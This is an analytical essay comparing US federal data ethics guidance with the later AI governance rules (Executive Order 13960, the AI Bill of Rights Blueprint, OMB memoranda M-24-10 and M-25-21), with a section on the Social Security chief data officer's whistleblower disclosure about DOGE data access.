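The British government took five years between its last two revisions, more than twice the interval the US government had set itself. But it had a permanent team that owned the document, published an email address for complaints and suggestions, and planned another version for the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether the new tool changes decisions. GDS announced it before anyone could have known, and teams seem as free to ignore it as US federal employees are to ignore the tenets.

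### The Social Security disclosure

In 2025 Charles Borges, the CDO of the Social Security Administration (SSA), complained that he could not find out what was happening to the agency's most sensitive data. Borges, a Navy veteran, had taken the post on 27 January that year. He had earlier contributed to the Federal Data Strategy as a White House fellow.

On 26 August his lawyers wrote to four congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints. Their letter, the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), concerns SSA employees who came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

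The first allegations are that in March 2025 DOGE staff gained access to databases outside the normal approval system. They could allegedly edit data and use a type of login that might not show who had used it. On 20 March a federal court barred DOGE from personal data held by SSA. The next evening, according to the letter, career officials were told to restore access for two DOGE employees, with wider privileges than before. On 24 March the agency's security office revoked access that lacked the proper requests.

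The more serious allegation came after the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions on 6 June while the case continued. Four days later, a DOGE-aligned employee asked for a cloud environment to hold a copy of Numident, the database of the information people submit to apply for a Social Security card. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the copy covered the names, birthdays and Social Security numbers of more than 300 million Americans.

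A career official warned in a risk assessment that unauthorised access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact" on beneficiaries, and recommended that the project not use live data. Another DOGE-aligned official approved the transfer on 25 June anyway. On 15 July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, authorised the system to operate, writing that "the business need is higher than the security risk". Borges's lawyers alleged that the system had no independent security controls and no independent record of who was using the data.

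Borges learned of all this from other people's reports. He raised it with his superiors on 6 August and then wrote to several offices for information. Two employees in the chief information officer's department replied, one with copies of the approvals, but the DOGE staff he contacted did not. The letter also says that SSA's lawyers had advised employees not to answer his questions. He resigned soon afterwards. The Daily Beast's *Social Security Whistleblower Pushed Out Amid DOGE Firestorm* quotes a letter in which he called his departure an "involuntary resignation" and wrote that the agency had made his duties "impossible to perform legally and ethically".

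Odom's *Social Security Chief Data Officer Blows the Whistle on DOGE* pointed out that SSA had reported no compromise of its systems and that Borges had not alleged a breach. Borges's complaint was about exposure to risk and the absence of oversight. In January 2026, SSA acknowledged that DOGE team members at the agency had accessed and shared sensitive data, according to PBS News Hour's *Whistleblower responds after DOJ says DOGE mishandled data* (2026). This supports his general concern but does not by itself establish what happened in the cloud environment.

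A second whistleblower then alleged that a DOGE worker had claimed to have two databases, Numident and a file of death records, at least one of them on a thumb drive. *New Social Security Whistleblower Alleges DOGE Worker Improperly Accessed*, from Rep. Larson's office, repeated the account from the *Washington Post*, but the allegation remains unproven.

Borges's lawyers cited the Privacy Act, the federal information security law, the computer fraud statute, tax confidentiality rules and the section of the U.S. Code that sets out a chief data officer's duties, but not the Framework. They had little reason to cite it, because their letter had to show violations of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a danger to the public, and ignoring voluntary guidance is none of these on its own.

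Several tenets still fit the alleged facts closely. Under Tenet 3, staff should access sensitive data only with proper approval, and under Tenet 4, the agency should protect people who report problems. Tenet 5 fits less well. It advises leaders to make specific people accountable, and Moghaddassi had already accepted "all risks" in writing for a system that ran in cloud accounts he owned. If the letter is right, nobody at the agency outside the project had the power to refuse. The Framework counts the CDO, the chief information officer and the general counsel as leaders who should all uphold the tenets, but it gives no advice on what a CDO should do when the other two obstruct that work.

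## How does it compare with later federal rules on AI, rights and safety?

The Federal Data Ethics Framework is voluntary and covers every use of federal data. The later federal rules on agencies' own AI, contained in a 2020 executive order and OMB memoranda from 2024 and 2025, are compulsory but narrower. Their strictest parts apply only to AI that can seriously affect a person's rights or safety. None of the three documents mentions the Framework. A 2022 White House white paper set out similar protections but was not binding.

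### Executive Order 13960

On 3 December 2020, two days after GSA announced the Framework, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020) on trustworthy AI in government. Agencies must follow it, but it gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

Under the order, agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles whenever they design, buy or use AI. Their AI must be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. Much of this overlaps with the Framework's tenets, but the order is firmer about shutting AI down. Agencies should keep a way to deactivate AI whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, which the benefits case for the Framework does not cover.

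The order does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulators or national security systems. It also leaves out AI research and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors.

The order's main practical requirement was an inventory. Every year, each agency had to list its non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI and check existing ones against the order. It had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire any that did not comply, and had to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". This wording made it easy for agencies to justify delays. Each agency also had to name an official to coordinate the work with its data governance body, and agencies were to share their inventories through the CDO Council and the council of chief information officers.

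The order cites the AI ethics principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies but not the Framework, which the same administration released that week. The Framework does not cite the order either, presumably because GSA finished the Framework first. Congress later told OMB's director to consider the order's principles when writing guidance on government AI, according to the copy of the statute at CustomsMobile, and OMB cited the order in both of its memoranda.

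### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, under President Biden. It is legally the weakest of the four documents because it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and no agency or company has to comply with it.

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including health care and government benefits. The system doesn't have to use AI or belong to the government. A simple formula that rejects all applicants above a certain income could be covered, and so could a private landlord's screening software.

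OSTP wrote its five principles from the viewpoint of the person affected:

- Systems should be safe and effective, with testing before use and monitoring afterwards.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and their designers should check for unequal results.
- People should have a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and get an explanation of its results.
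- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix a problem.

The principles in OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights are addressed to designers, developers and deployers in general, with no responsible official and no deadline. On consent, OSTP went further than the Framework, whose Tenet 5 advises officials only to tell people about potential uses of their data. OSTP wanted those who build and run systems to seek permission and respect people's decisions "to the greatest extent possible".

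When OSTP describes related policy, it cites Executive Order 13960 and the Fair Information Practice Principles but not the Framework. The Framework also uses those older privacy principles, so any ideas it shares with OSTP's document may come from them and are weak evidence that OSTP drew on GSA's work.

### OMB's 2024 memorandum

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, made detailed safeguards compulsory for agencies. OMB gave the public more than a month to comment on the draft in late 2023, according to its response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). GSA had allowed two weeks for comments on the Framework.

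The memorandum applied to independent regulators, which the 2020 order had left out, but not to national security systems or most research. OMB required extra safeguards, called minimum practices, for two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

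OMB also listed uses that it presumed to affect safety, such as controlling nuclear reactors, or rights, such as deciding parole. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption only after a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

Nine minimum practices applied to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt them or stop using the AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB did not define an unacceptable impediment, but officers had to justify each waiver in writing, report it and review it annually.

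The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies, or to AI that an agency used only to evaluate a possible purchase or carry out the required tests. OMB referred agencies to the Blueprint and to a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for further good practice. The Data Ethics Framework would have fitted easily into that list, especially because OMB wanted agencies to document where their data came from and whom it represented.

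### What the 2025 memorandum changed

On 3 April 2025, four months after the deadline in M-24-10, the second Trump administration replaced that memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The new memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a single category that covers effects on both rights and safety. OMB reduced the fifteen practices to seven, partly by merging them. In the table, an asterisk marks practices that applied only to rights-impacting AI in 2024.

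| Safeguard | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, risks and quality of the data; do not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Record the purpose, data, likely impacts and costs; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Testing before use | Test under conditions close to real use | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks |
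| Independent review | Review by an office not directly involved in development | Review by someone in the agency not involved in development, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| New risks | Reduce them, or stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable | Reduce them, or stop if proper mitigation is impossible |
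| Staff training | Periodic training for people who operate the AI | The same |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not make without extra human involvement | Provide oversight suitable for the use |
| Public notice | Describe the AI in plain language and tell people who deal with it | No separate practice |
| Discrimination* | Test for significant differences between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | No separate test; describe data on protected groups and plans to reduce unlawful discrimination |
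| Consultation* | Consult affected communities and use their feedback | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision* | Tell the person when AI led to it | No separate practice |
| Appeal* | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Opting out* | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | No general practice |

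OMB kept the grounds for waivers but left out the extensions. It also exempted pilot programmes of "limited scale and duration" if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. It set no limit on how many people a pilot could involve or how many months it could last.

The 2025 list of presumed uses is shorter and no longer names tenant screening, emotion detection, child custody recommendations or election systems, though some of these could still meet the general definition. The test for the remaining uses also became narrower. In 2024, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, but in 2025 the AI had to be a principal basis for it. If a caseworker usually follows a tool's ranking of applications but also reads the file, the tool might have met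 the 2024 test but not the 2025 one.

IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* quoted Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the new guidance "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place". That is a fair description of the guidance on testing, impact assessments and monitoring, but it is less convincing for people affected by a decision, who lost the specific rules on notice, opting out and tests for unequal results.

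### Chief AI officers and chief data officers

Both memoranda gave agencies 60 days to have a chief AI officer in place, who advises the agency's head, keeps the AI inventory and oversees compliance. An agency can give the job to its CDO if that person has significant expertise in AI. The 2024 memorandum also required that a primary role of the officer at major agencies be AI, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general". The 2025 memorandum omits this requirement, which made it easier to combine the two posts.

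A CDO who is not also the chief AI officer has a smaller role. Under the 2024 memorandum, the chief AI officer worked with the CDO and others to list, share and release the data used to develop and test AI. OMB's 2025 memorandum encouraged the two officials to agree on common data formats. Both memoranda also required major agencies to have an AI governance board that included someone responsible for data. Neither changed the CDO's legal duties.

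OMB requires agencies to check the data behind a high-impact model as part of the AI impact assessment, which the chief AI officer's processes must cover. It did not make chief data officers (CDOs) responsible for that check. A sensible chief AI officer would still ask the CDO for help, because the CDO is more likely to know how the agency collected its records and what is missing from them.

The 2025 memorandum also told agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably officials accountable for the results the AI is meant to achieve. These officials know the work well, but they may have the most to gain from keeping a tool running. They receive the independent reviewer's comments when they decide, but OMB did not give the reviewer power to veto the decision.

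Chief AI officers face a similar conflict because they promote AI and can also excuse a system from a safeguard. They already had both roles in 2024, but a fact sheet on the 2025 guidance emphasized promotion more, describing them as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk.

### The benefits tool under OMB's rules

The tool in the Framework's case would almost certainly have come under either memorandum, because it decides who is eligible for a government benefit. Before using it, the agency would have had to test it, assess its impact and get an independent review. If the outside developer withheld the code, models or data, the agency could have tested the tool by submitting queries and studying the outputs.

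In 2024, the agency also had to compare the tool's performance across demographic groups, which would have produced evidence on the bias that the case's title suggests. Under the 2025 rules, an agency could complete its assessment without that comparison, but it would still have to describe any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination and monitor for violations of civil rights law.

Neither set of minimum practices required the agency to keep the training data. OMB only recommended that agencies retain sufficient rights to data in their contracts. The reviewers in the case would have had test results and a written account of where the data came from and how the developer prepared them, but they might still have been unable to rebuild the model.

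The Framework asks how often an agency checks a tool for drift. In 2024, OMB required at least one human review a year, with new tests each time. The 2025 memorandum let agencies choose the interval but said more about the purpose of monitoring, which "must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances", changes to the system and changes in the data.

Neither memorandum required a caseworker to approve every refusal. The 2024 version came closer, because it required the agency to identify the decisions that the tool could not make without a person. The 2025 version required the agency to provide suitable oversight, so the extent of human review depends largely on what the agency considers suitable.

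The largest difference concerns notice. The Framework asked whether applicants should know that their data drive automated decisions. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people when their use of AI led to a refusal and whether they had a right to appeal. The 2025 memorandum dropped the notice requirement but kept appeals where appropriate. Other laws may still entitle applicants to reasons for a refusal. But someone who does not know that software was involved will probably argue about their income or paperwork and not question the model.

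Both memoranda would have required the agency to stop using the tool if it could not follow the minimum practices, unless it had a waiver. Complaints alone would not have required it to stop. OMB also did not tell agencies to reopen past refusals, so applicants who never appealed might have received nothing even after the agency found a fault.

### Data use without AI

Neither memorandum would have applied if the agency had used ordinary software with eligibility rules written by its staff. OMB excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats routine office tasks. A mistake in an eligibility rule could still lead the agency to refuse thousands of people. The Federal Data Strategy team named robotic process automation among the technologies officials should watch under Tenet 7, and the other tenets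 apply to it too.

Much of the harm officials can do with data involves no automated decision. In the Framework's second case, an agency that enforces the Animal Welfare Act publishes its inspection results. Because of a lawsuit and privacy concerns, it removes reports that identify people or businesses accused but not convicted of abuse. Activists object, and during a change of leadership the communications staff receive conflicting views about what to do.

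The questions in that case are whether the agency could have redacted the reports, whether outsiders could combine them with other data to identify someone, and how people can report mistakes. AI rules don't help answer them. Those rules would also have had little bearing on the copied Social Security database, where the dispute was over access and security.

Even for AI, OMB's definition of risk leaves out the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data used to train a model or fed into it. Privacy law and other OMB policies cover some of these concerns, and the framework's tenets cover them in general terms.

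### The April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to have a record of the minimum practices for each high-impact AI use ready for OMB to inspect, or safely stop that use. They also had to publish their AI inventories and a summary of each waiver. The 2025 memorandum did not require them to publish impact assessments or test results. The public could therefore find out that an agency used AI on benefit claims and had waived a safeguard, but might not find out how often the tool was wrong.

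OMB reserved the right to hold "periodic accountability reviews", but the memorandum did not provide for routine audits by anyone outside the agency. In 2024, OMB suggested that agencies consider giving their inspector general's office a seat on the AI governance board. The 2025 list of board members omits that office, though inspectors general can still open audits on their own authority.

### Do compulsory rules slow useful AI?

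In the White House's announcement of the 2025 memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). Delay does harm people. If a good tool could cut the wait for a payment from a month to a day, each month spent on assessments would leave applicants short of money. A small agency may also lack the staff to carry out fifteen practices.

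But the 2024 safeguards can explain only part of the delay. They had been compulsory for only four months when Barbaccia spoke, although preparing for them may have held up some projects earlier. Barbaccia also blamed procurement, a separate problem. The minimum practices never applied to most routine uses, such as software that summarises meeting notes.

The case for requiring tests is strongest where an agency saves money by using a tool and applicants are harmed by its mistakes. A manager under pressure to clear a backlog can easily put off a voluntary test. If a rule bars the agency from using the tool until it has been tested, putting off the test also delays the manager's use of the tool. The rule also gives the agency a reason to demand documentation from the developer before signing a contract.

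Even under compulsory rules, an agency can sign the form but test the tool poorly. OMB's memoranda also gave applicants no rights of their own, so enforcement depended on the agency and on OMB, which could rewrite the rules, as it did in 2025. A test before launch, regular checks and notice to people who are refused seem a small burden for a tool that decides benefits. The pilot exemption is a reasonable way to let agencies try such a tool sooner, if the pilot is small and refused applicants can get a decision from a person.
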